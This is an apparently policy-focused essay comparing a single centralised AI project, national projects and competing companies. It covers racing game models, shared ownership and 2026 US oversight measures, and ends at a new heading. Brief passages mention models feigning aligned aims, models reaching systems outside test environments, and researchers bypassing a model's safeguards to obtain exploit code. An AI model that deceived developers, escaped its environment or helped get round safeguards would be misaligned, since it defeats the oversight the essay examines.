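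He attributes the corruption to ordinary causes. Most people have both generous and selfish motives, and they behave well partly because others reward good conduct and punish bad. Someone with enough power no longer feels those pressures. Subordinates hide bad news, so the leader becomes less well informed. People who acted unethically to gain power may invent excuses for it, which makes it easier to do so again. An organisation that expects to become very powerful will also attract people who want to control it, including some who didn't help found it and don't share its aims.

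Cotton-Barratt thinks much of this danger would recede if there were three projects instead of one. Each would have to sell useful services to the rest of the world. People outside the projects would become more capable, and could demand proof that the AI systems weren't secretly loyal to their makers. If one project behaved badly, the other two could punish it. He admits that the three might collude, and that three is still a small number. He wrote the essay as a deliberately one-sided warning, and accepts that a single project might be inevitable or even the best option.

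If there are three projects at the start, there may be fewer at the end. If each believes that the winner will dominate the others, competition favors people willing to take risks to win, and the winner may be less restrained than a project with several governments on its board. Cotton-Barratt prefers a large international coalition to a single company or country. But he doubts that the coalition could get real consent from citizens if AI were advancing quickly, and he would trust its founders more if they admitted that they were doing something wrong in itself.

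### Innovation and the failings of government

The free-market case starts from the fact that nobody knows in advance which technical approaches will work, so it's better for many companies to try different ones. Adam Thierer argues this in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which he wrote in June after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies. Thierer describes markets as a process of discovery in which new firms keep replacing old ones. He notes that the public hadn't heard of some of today's leading AI firms a few years ago. Government ownership would replace this process with officials deciding which companies and methods to support.

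Even the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, warns that national monopolies don't necessarily make a country more competitive. A reader of Forethought's paper argued that progress depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire or which experiments to run, so a single project would probably be less well run than the best of several companies.

But faster progress is an advantage only to people who want AI to advance faster. John Wentworth, another of the paper's readers, thought a merger's most important effect would be to slow progress greatly. He cited nuclear fusion, where many small groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until one faction won most of the funding for a single large design. Others replied that fusion had been waiting for better magnets and electronics. If Wentworth is right, someone who fears losing control of AI could see the slowdown as a reason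 for a merger. But a merger might also slow safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded in their own proposal for a monopoly that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress on safety.

Thierer also objects to how governments behave once they control an industry. He quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes under constant pressure to protect the companies it regulates. Kahn joined the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and fares, in the late 1970s and concluded that abolishing it was the only effective way to help passengers. As a recent example, Thierer cites the Trump administration's use of its special stake in the partnership between Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. He thinks officials with a similar stake in an AI company could pressure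 the company over what its models tell people.

These examples show how political control can make an industry wasteful and unfair, but they are weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. A later government can end excessive airfares, as happened under Kahn. Trial and error works when people survive the errors, and supporters of a single project fear that one error with a superintelligence could be permanent. Thierer also writes about ownership by the US government alone, whereas in an international project other governments might block one member's favouritism. Each government would still have its own favourites.

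Thierer's position also fits badly with Hadshar and Davidson's. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation to government ownership, and criticises licensing and lengthy reviews. Hadshar and Davidson rely on regulation to slow the race between companies, and suggest, among other measures, requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model. Someone who wants competing companies therefore has to choose between the freedom Thierer values and the restraint that Hadshar and Davidson's verdict depends on.

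The companies' own history is a reason to want more restraint. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, point out that the founders of both firms feared what unrestrained corporations would do with AI and promised to put the public interest first. In their view, market incentives then turned both firms into the kind of corporation their founders had warned about. A regulator would have to resist the same incentives for years, and Kahn's account of the airlines suggests it might end up protecting the companies instead.

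## The case for national projects, and the danger of a race between states

A national project would end the race between one country's AI companies but leave the world with several developers. If the United States created one, China would still develop AI separately, and its main competitor would be the US government instead of American companies. Whether such a project makes AI safer therefore depends heavily on how other governments respond.

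### Aschenbrenner's Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for a national project that later writers mostly argue with. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, once officials saw that AGI would decide wars. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought the companies would probably work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without formal nationalisation. No such project exists at the end of 2026, but his forecast extends to the end of 2028.

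He also thought the government should be in charge, because a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow it, and he didn't want a chief executive to have that power. Americans restrain their government's use of nuclear weapons through courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders, and nobody proposes giving private companies nuclear weapons as a further check. But officers' refusal restrains a government only because it needs people to carry out its orders, and AI systems could do much of that work.

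Aschenbrenner considered security a sufficient reason for a national project. If China stole the model weights, it would have its own copy of the superintelligence, and American precautions would no longer matter. He believed only a government could provide the necessary vetting, surveillance and physical protection.

His safety argument is about speed. During an intelligence explosion, the people in charge might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run by three months because some test results looked ambiguous. He doubted that a regulator could keep up. Separate companies would also have to coordinate before they could use part of America's lead for safety work, whereas a single project could simply stop.

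Aschenbrenner wasn't confident that the government would do this well. He noted that the Manhattan Project started badly. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months. Aschenbrenner still preferred a government project to a group of start-ups. Soon afterwards, in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, as Rendall and colleagues report.

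### Nationalisation from the left

More recent calls for nationalisation have a different purpose. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He cites a draft bill from Anthropic under which, by his account, regulators would block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. He also cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Both are reasons to distrust the companies, but they don't show that a government would accept less risk.

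Many readers thought Ackerman wanted a bailout. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, whereas France paid heavily for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. He sees the question as one of sovereignty and would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, so the owners would certainly sue. His plan is also in tension with his objection that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, because seizing them under a defence law would give that state their models outright.

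Schneier and Sanders would nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors gave up on them. Congress would oversee their research as it oversees the national laboratories, and local or regional public utilities would run the data centres. The new agencies would stop pursuing AGI and would avoid the duplicate training runs that competitors now pay for. This plan is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's project and should alarm China much less. But it wouldn't end the race at home, because Google DeepMind and other private developers could carry on. Several readers of the essay said they didn't trust the current administration, or any government, with the laboratories.

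Public ownership has support on the right as well as the left. In July, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize AI Companies* (2026) mocked Republicans for giving the federal government stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists. Supporters of nationalisation may therefore disagree about whether a national project should try to win the AI race, share the profits or abandon AGI.

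### What a national project would have to achieve

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a national project meant to win the race. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. In their scenario, the US government takes control of American frontier AI development, races to superintelligence and uses the resulting military advantage to control AI development everywhere else.

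They list seven ways the plan could fail. China might overtake the United States. Terrorists might get hold of dangerous models. Another nuclear power might start a war to stop the project. The project might run out of compute or ideas before it built a superintelligence, or it might build one it couldn't control. Even a controllable superintelligence might not overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents. Someone inside the American government might use the superintelligence to seize power, or fear of such abuse might prevent the government from using it at all.

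Any one of these failures would defeat the plan. Suppose the project had an 80% chance of avoiding each one, independently of the others. Its chance of avoiding all seven would be about 21%. Even at 90% each, it would be 48%, so the plan would be more likely to fail than to succeed even though every part of it looked promising. The real risks aren't independent, since a long lead would help with several of them, so the overall chance could be better.

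Barnett and Scher consider the project unacceptably dangerous mainly because it would rush through the most dangerous stage, when AI systems would do much of the research and a sufficiently advanced system could pretend to share its makers' aims. Developers would need time to notice and solve such problems. Barnett and Scher compare the project with three other scenarios: light regulation of private companies, roughly as now; a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI work; and a global halt.

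| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Compared with light regulation, the national project does better only on misuse. Its risk of loss of control stays high, although Aschenbrenner wanted central command partly so that someone could slow development down. These ratings are judgements and reflect Barnett and Scher's view that nobody is close to knowing how to control a superintelligence. A reader who thought control was fairly easy would lower the rating for loss of control, but would still have to consider the last two ratings.

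Barnett and Scher would rather give governments an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring needed to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments would use it to impose a halt that could last decades, during which an international project might develop advanced AI slowly. Barnett and Scher concede that a global halt isn't politically possible now, and that central control of computer chips could itself help an authoritarian government. They also think a national project could help because it would be easier to stop than several companies, and its staff could turn to building the off switch if its leaders recognised the danger, though those leaders might have to give up great power to do so.

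### How a rival could respond

A national project might lengthen America's lead or, as Forethought's Hadshar and Davidson warn, prompt China to centralise too, perhaps more efficiently. They give no numbers, but an invented example shows why the response matters. Suppose that separate American companies would reach AGI in 24 months and China in 36. Centralising saves the United States four months, and China's response saves China six:

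| | United States reaches AGI | China reaches AGI | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither centralises | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| Only the United States centralises | Month 20 | Month 36 | 16 months |
| Both centralise | Month 20 | Month 30 | 10 months |

If the United States centralises AI development and China doesn't respond, the United States can pause for 16 months without falling behind. If China does respond, the United States can pause for only 10 months, two fewer than if the American companies had stayed separate. In general, centralising lengthens the American lead only if the United States gains more time than its rival does.

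The table also shows that the American speed-up doesn't change the United States' deadline for finishing first, which depends only on when China finishes. Without centralisation, American developers could keep working on safety until month 36, but if both countries centralise, they have to finish by month 30. The speed-up gives the United States more of that time with an AGI available to help with the safety work, which supporters of a single project consider especially valuable.

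If the lead is only seven months, as Finke assumes, the same changes would cut it to five, and theft of the model weights could remove most of what was left.

Leaving AI to companies may also avoid provoking China. Barnett and Scher think China would be less alarmed by companies doing ordinary business than by an openly military project. Avoiding provocation matters more if, as Rendall and colleagues believe, China isn't yet set on racing to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner would presumably answer that China will notice eventually, and that the United States would then regret having waited.

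A rival that can't catch up might try to sabotage the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that one state's superintelligence would endanger other states whether or not that state could control it. They expect those states to disable a threatening project before it succeeds, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view, a US Manhattan Project for superintelligence would typically end in extreme escalation.

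The threat of sabotage could be useful if it persuaded everyone to go slowly. A state might start by corrupting training data or attacking computer systems, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Barnett and Scher cite as precedents the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's.

The threat works only if each state can see what the other is doing and stop it before it finishes. That is plausible while frontier training needs many thousands of chips in large buildings, but less so if better methods need fewer chips. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let a rival government in. Using a method of sabotage might also teach the victim how to block it next time. Barnett and Scher suggest that states could agree not to put data centres in bunkers or submarines.

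This conflicts with the security that Aschenbrenner wanted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles are the only threat left. A well-protected national project would be safer from thieves, but a rival determined to stop it would have fewer options short of war. Even a stable standoff would not solve the problem of control, because two countries that no longer feared each other's weapons could still rush to superintelligence for profit.

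### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. They grant their opponents' assumptions that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. The first assumption requires a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It also requires some way to defeat nuclear deterrents.

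From these assumptions they derive three dangers:

- **War.** A government that understood what was coming would treat a rival's project as a threat to its existence. It might steal the research and keep pace. If it couldn't, it would have a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished.
- **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat the world's armies would be catastrophic if it escaped control. The sudden jump needed for a decisive advantage would also leave little time to develop safeguards, and competitors would have an incentive to spend less on them.
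- **The end of democracy at home.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Haste and secrecy would make it harder for anyone to hold them to account.

Katzke and Futerman consider and reject three ways a country might race to build superintelligence without provoking a war. If its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do, there would be no race to win. The country would struggle to hide its project, because large data centres are hard to conceal and even the Manhattan Project leaked. If its rivals held back from attacking because they expected to win themselves, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

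Aschenbrenner can't easily deny that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, because his case for a national project depends on it. Other supporters of a national project could deny it. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. But if he is right, coming second wouldn't be fatal, and the United States could settle for a general technological advantage.

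A defender of racing could more plausibly deny that a rational rival would attack. Katzke and Futerman accept that full nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for the attacker as letting the United States finish, so their argument works only if the rival believes it could keep the war limited. The rival would also have to decide when to strike, probably on uncertain evidence, and each month it could reasonably wait for more. The Soviet Union responded to the Manhattan Project by spying on it, though the two countries were allies at the time. These points don't make war unlikely enough to ignore, and they don't address the other two dangers.

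Both countries should want to avoid a dangerous race, but each may still race for fear of the other. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders believe they have a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse their choice.

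They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their example gives these payoffs, with the American one first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the chance that China holds back is p, the United States gets an average payoff of 10p by holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, by racing. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above one in nine. With these payoffs, even weak evidence of China's restraint would justify holding back, so Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments could cooperate without perfect ways to check on each other.

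The threshold is low because a country gains little by racing alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, holding back would make sense for the United States only if it thought China was at least as likely to hold back as to race. If the payoff were 12, racing would be better whatever China did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Governments that disagree about the dangers of superintelligence may therefore be playing different games, and the more optimistic one will be harder to restrain.

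### Pre-emption when everyone shares the disaster

Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised 2026), reaches a gloomier result by starting with the race already under way. His model has two identical players, each deciding whether to deploy AGI before the other does. A working AGI is worth V to the winner and, in the simplest version, nothing to the loser. Deploying costs I. The system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it isn't safe, both players lose D.

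The player who deploys can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I. The player who waits while the other deploys can expect −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so deploying is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

If V is 25, I is 10, π is 80% and D is 100, deploying first has an expected payoff of −10 and letting the rival deploy first has an expected payoff of −20, so a rational player deploys even though it expects to lose. If D rises to 1,000, the payoffs fall to −190 and −200, and deploying first is still better by 10. With D at 100, a player will deploy once V exceeds 12.5 but can't expect to break even until V reaches 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". It widens as D grows, because a worse disaster raises the break-even point but not the value of V at which a player deploys.

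The model also shows how good intentions could make things worse. Suppose one country believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. In the example, it would then deploy its system, however little that system was worth, to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. A larger D would strengthen this motive. Tan therefore doubts that a serious accident would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

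Sharing the prize is one way to change them. If the loser were sure of 40% of V, neither player in the example would deploy until V reached 62.5, the point at which the expected benefit covers both countries' losses. A penalty of 2D for deploying an unsafe system would have the same effect. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe as security, but thinks smaller penalties would still help.

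Tan's main result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if you don't. If both players waited, neither would suffer the disaster, and in the example both would be better off than if either deployed. Tan acknowledges that other researchers found cooperation could be stable before a race begins, if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. His result suggests that restraint is much harder to arrange once each side expects the other to deploy, but it doesn't refute Katzke and Futerman.

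In the model, both players also face the same losses, and neither can make its system safer by spending more on research. Tan compares the payoffs at a single moment and doesn't work out when the players would deploy their systems. The loser gets nothing unless the players agree to share, which exaggerates the pressure to win if a country that comes second would still be prosperous and independent.

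In the model, merging one country's companies doesn't solve the problem, because two states still face each other with the same payoffs. A single global project would have no rival to pre-empt. In the example, it could wait until V reached 62.5 instead of deploying at 12.5, if its governors counted every country's losses as their own.

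## Designs between one project and many

Governments can centralise part of AI development and leave the rest to separate companies. They might spread ownership of the companies across many countries, put one stage of training in a single project, or require permission before anyone trains a stronger model. The United States has been trying its own mix since June 2026.

### Shared ownership

Bostrom's AGI Corp, with shareholders around the world, is one version of his open global investment model. The model relies on ordinary company and property law, which Bostrom thinks may be sturdier than an organisation created specially for AGI. A foreign government with a stake in the leading company would receive some of the profits and votes, so it should have less reason to race the company or sabotage it.

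In the one-company version, AGI Corp could issue shares with different voting power. Bostrom's illustration has class A shares with one vote, class B with ten and class C with 1,000. Anyone could buy class A. Classes B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with class C going to founders and other key parties. This would reward countries for accepting the framework, but it could also leave very few people in control. Suppose every share earned the same profit and the company issued them in these proportions:

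| Class | Share of profits | Votes per share | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 31% |
| B | 9.9% | 10 | 34% |
| C | 0.1% | 1,000 | 35% |

The owners of one share in a thousand would outvote the owners of the 90%. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be widely spread, but he also suggests share classes to let founders keep control when they bring in new investors. His possible limit of 20% for any one country would have little effect unless it covered votes as well as shares.

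In the version with many companies, the government wouldn't favour one firm or hold back the others. Investors could buy shares in all the serious contenders and profit whichever won. Bostrom sees a case for competition if AGI turns out to be just another widely useful technology, and for a single company if it could escape control. Competition limits what a conscientious company can achieve, because another firm may sell the harmful product it refuses to make.

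### Protecting the company from its host

If a company built AGI, its home government would be tempted to take over the company. Bostrom wants American leaders to promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise it or force foreign shareholders to sell. The company could hold some of its intellectual property through overseas firms, as oil and mining companies do in unstable countries, and keep some data centres and model weights abroad. Politicians and wealthy people who owned shares would have their own reasons to oppose a seizure.

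He also suggests a switch that several countries would control together. Each country would have a cryptographic key and use it to send signed messages regularly to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If M countries hold keys and N messages are required, the data centres stop once M − N + 1 countries stop sending them. With nine countries and four required messages, it would take six countries to halt the data centres. Under MacAskill's plan, by contrast, a single founder could shut them down.

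The American government would still control the buildings, so its engineers might remove the switch unless the chips were tamper-resistant. A cyberattack that blocked the messages would also stop the machines. Stopping is a reasonable way for a safety device to fail, but it would be expensive for a company whose customers depend on the machines.

Bostrom still wants the American government to oversee the company's safety. He expects ordinary rule-making to be too slow during an intelligence explosion, so officials might meet the company's leaders regularly, work inside the firm or join a board that monitors it continuously. These arrangements are hard to reconcile with the protections for investors, because a government involved enough to stop a dangerous training run within days would also be well placed to take the company over. Foreign shareholders might not be able to tell a safety halt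 from the start of a seizure.

### How it compares with Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat

A Manhattan-style project would need huge sums of public money and would take control from the companies that now lead the field. Bostrom expects their owners and staff to find shared ownership easier to accept. He also thinks power would be less concentrated under shared ownership, because the company and the government could each obstruct the other. He calculates that worldwide shareholding would spread profits and influence more evenly than an American national project.

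He concedes that a project modelled on CERN could be fairer and more acceptable to other great powers. But governments would have to pay for it and negotiate its rules, and having staff from all over the world would make it hard to keep secrets. An AGI project couldn't tolerate leaks the way CERN can.

Intelsat is the closest of the three to Bostrom's model, since its members invested money, earned a return and had votes roughly in proportion to their contributions. The main difference is that private investors could also own shares in AGI Corp. Some governments might still prefer an Intelsat for AGI, partly because an official organisation seems more legitimate than a foreign company and partly because the United States would tax AGI Corp's profits.

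Intelsat didn't stop the Soviet Union and its partners from building a rival network called Intersputnik. Bostrom accepts that shared ownership wouldn't prevent competing projects by itself either. China might keep developing AI even if it owned a large part of AGI Corp, because the United States could refuse to sell China the best systems. Shared ownership might then only make China's effort somewhat less urgent.

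Critics doubt that governments would honour investors' rights. China restricts foreign investment and has great influence over its companies, and the United States might break its promises once AGI became valuable enough. Bostrom replies that this makes the model less likely to happen but no less desirable, and that demand for American bonds shows investors still expect the country to keep its financial commitments. But distrust would also make the model less desirable, because one of its main benefits is supposed to be that foreign investors stop racing when they trust the arrangement.

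Others complain that the model resembles the status quo and does little about misuse or AI systems that escape control. Bostrom answers that governments can add rules for those problems, though he accepts that people who want to pause AI altogether need a different proposal. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objects that the model would reward company leaders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely. Bostrom thinks it might be bad to retroactively punish people financially for following existing incentives, and prefers moral blame. He would allow higher taxes on the companies, but not rates close to 100%.

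### One shared stage

Another design would centralise only pre-training, the first and most costly stage of building a model, when it learns general patterns from enormous amounts of data. Companies then use post-training to make the model follow instructions, solve problems or act as an agent.

A single "Pre-Training Project" would train the underlying model and test it for catastrophic risks. It could do only the post-training those jobs required, such as making AI agents to help with its research. More than five private companies would adapt the model, test its safety for particular uses, sell access to it and build products. Only the project could increase the effective compute used in pre-training, so Western companies would no longer race one another at that stage, though China could still race the project.

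The main limits on the project would be close monitoring and a strict ban on other activities. It couldn't sell AI services to the public or use its most capable systems for lobbying. The companies would compete on price, and would have the expertise and motive to complain if the project favoured one of them or started selling products itself. Even the proposal's supporters say more work is needed to find out whether these limits would hold.

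Allowing the project to build research agents is the weakest part of the confinement. During an intelligence explosion, those agents could be the most powerful systems in the world, and the project would have them before anyone else. A ban on selling products wouldn't stop the project's leaders from using the agents secretly. Monitors would need to see how the project used its computers internally and have the authority to stop it.

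The project would also have to give the companies access to the model. If it gave each of them the weights, thieves could steal them from at least five more places. If it kept the weights and let companies adapt the model on the project's servers, it could cut off a company that criticised it. Racing might also move to post-training, with companies competing to build more capable agents from the same model.

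### Permission to train, and older weights for rivals

Governments could leave all the work with the companies and centralise only the decision to move to more capable models. Under the approval rule that Hadshar and Davidson suggest, one body would decide when anyone could train a significantly more capable model. It could give all qualified companies permission at the same time, so that a company waiting for its safety results wouldn't fall behind the others.

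The body would have to decide before the new model existed. Compute alone would be a poor guide, as this year's Claude models show. The body could instead look at how the company's previous model behaved and what the company had done about that model's faults, but this would require far more skill and access than judging by compute.

An American approval body would probably need a new law from Congress. The First Amendment is a further complication because it may protect some of what developers publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any system for licensing them include free-speech protections. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) are optimistic about enforcement, arguing that governments can constrain frontier development in ways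 that independent auditors can check.

Hadshar and Davidson's other rule, the sale of older weights to rivals, would limit the leader to a tenfold advantage in effective compute. The length of that lead depends on how fast the frontier is moving. If the effective compute behind the best model grows by a factor of g each year, a tenfold gap lasts 12/log<sub>10</sub>(g) months:

| Yearly growth at the frontier | Time covered by a tenfold gap |
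|---|---|
| 10 times | 12 months |
| 100 times | 6 months |
| 1,000 times | 4 months |

The rule on selling weights would therefore keep rivals closer to the leader just as progress became most dangerous. This would make it harder for one company to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but it would also leave the leader less time to pause. An approval body could solve that problem by making everyone wait, so the sale of weights works better with an approval body than alone.

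### Safety work between competitors

Companies can cooperate without waiting for a regulator. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways to do so, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses, sharing computers for safety research, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. Six large companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share some safety information, though they have published few details of how they do it.

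Competition law may discourage developers from cooperating more closely. Antitrust authorities exist partly to stop rivals from fixing prices, dividing up markets or agreeing to produce less. Sharing test results can reveal a company's plans to its competitors, and a joint pause means every participant delays its next product. Hassabis's condition for supporting a pause is that all the other big companies agree to one, and an agreement of that kind would worry a competition lawyer.

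Felstead points out that fear of a lawsuit can prevent useful cooperation even if the companies would win in court. Until 2024, the two American antitrust agencies had joint guidelines recognising that collaboration between competitors could benefit consumers. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead proposes clearer guidance, or legislation modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing.

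Legal protection would have to cover a pause for safety but not a cartel that kept prices high or smaller competitors out. Even then, joining would be voluntary, and a developer that refused to join a pause would gain the most from everyone else's restraint.

### What the United States tried in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a model called Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. President Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told officials to create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted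 partners. They would choose those partners together with the government.

The order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI. But it also leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department soon used one of those powers.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group working on cyber defence. Three days later the government put both under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

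Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could reproduce the attack. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

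Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the danger look small. But if its tests were right, the government withdrew a leading model over something that competitors' models could also do. One of those models, Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, remained available throughout.

OpenAI avoided a similar order by cooperating in advance. When it introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it limited access to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI called this a short-term step and didn't want it to become the normal way to release models. The administration cleared a broad launch around 8 July.

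In August, the large developers met officials at the White House and agreed on the voluntary framework that the order had called for, which the government kept secret. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A nonprofit sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration still refused to hand over the main ones (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The secrecy makes it hard for a new company to know what it must do before a release, so a rule meant to restrain the largest developers may also protect them from competition.

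### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the president's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies' signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments.

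The companies agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Staff monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks or might hack other systems unintentionally.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls.
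4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that Congress or regulators might later turn the measures into binding rules. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) points out that the agreement mentions no penalties, apparently lets companies choose their own evaluators and doesn't require them to publish what the evaluators find. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

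The accord puts no limit on how fast a company may develop AI or how capable its models may become. Its outside audits could still be valuable if the evaluators are independent and the boards listen to them. But a company that ignored an audit that found problems would risk only its reputation, and perhaps not even that if the findings stayed private.

### How much control Washington has

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the order, the export controls and the approval of GPT-5.6 together amount to licensing. The argument is strong for releases. OpenAI had seen the government shut off Anthropic's best models, so it had good reason to treat a request as an instruction. The government also acted within three days of a release, which weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that regulators of separate companies would be too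 slow.

The government's power over earlier stages is much weaker. The order doesn't require developers to get permission to train a model. It defines covered models by their hacking ability, so a model that deceived its developers but was mediocre at hacking could be exempt. A company can also use a new model internally for AI research before releasing it. Reviewing releases helps prevent misuse by customers, but it would do little to slow an intelligence explosion inside a company.

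Legal critics disagree about what is wrong with the arrangement. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the order a workable basis for regulation but argues that it should have been mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that it depends on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rule-making. Both can be right, because a company may feel compelled to obey yet have no published rule to rely on in court.

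That discretion creates a risk of concentrated power even though the developers remain separate. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who secretly lets his own party use a new model before an election and denies it to the opposition. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, but with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

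The June controls also matter for Bostrom's plan. A foreign shareholder in Anthropic would have kept its shares that month but lost access to the company's best models overnight. Governments deciding whether to invest in AGI Corp instead of building their own AI would probably want protection against losing access too. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that it is still unclear whether the secret framework even allows American developers to share models with foreign governments.

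## Does rivalry make developers less careful? What formal models show

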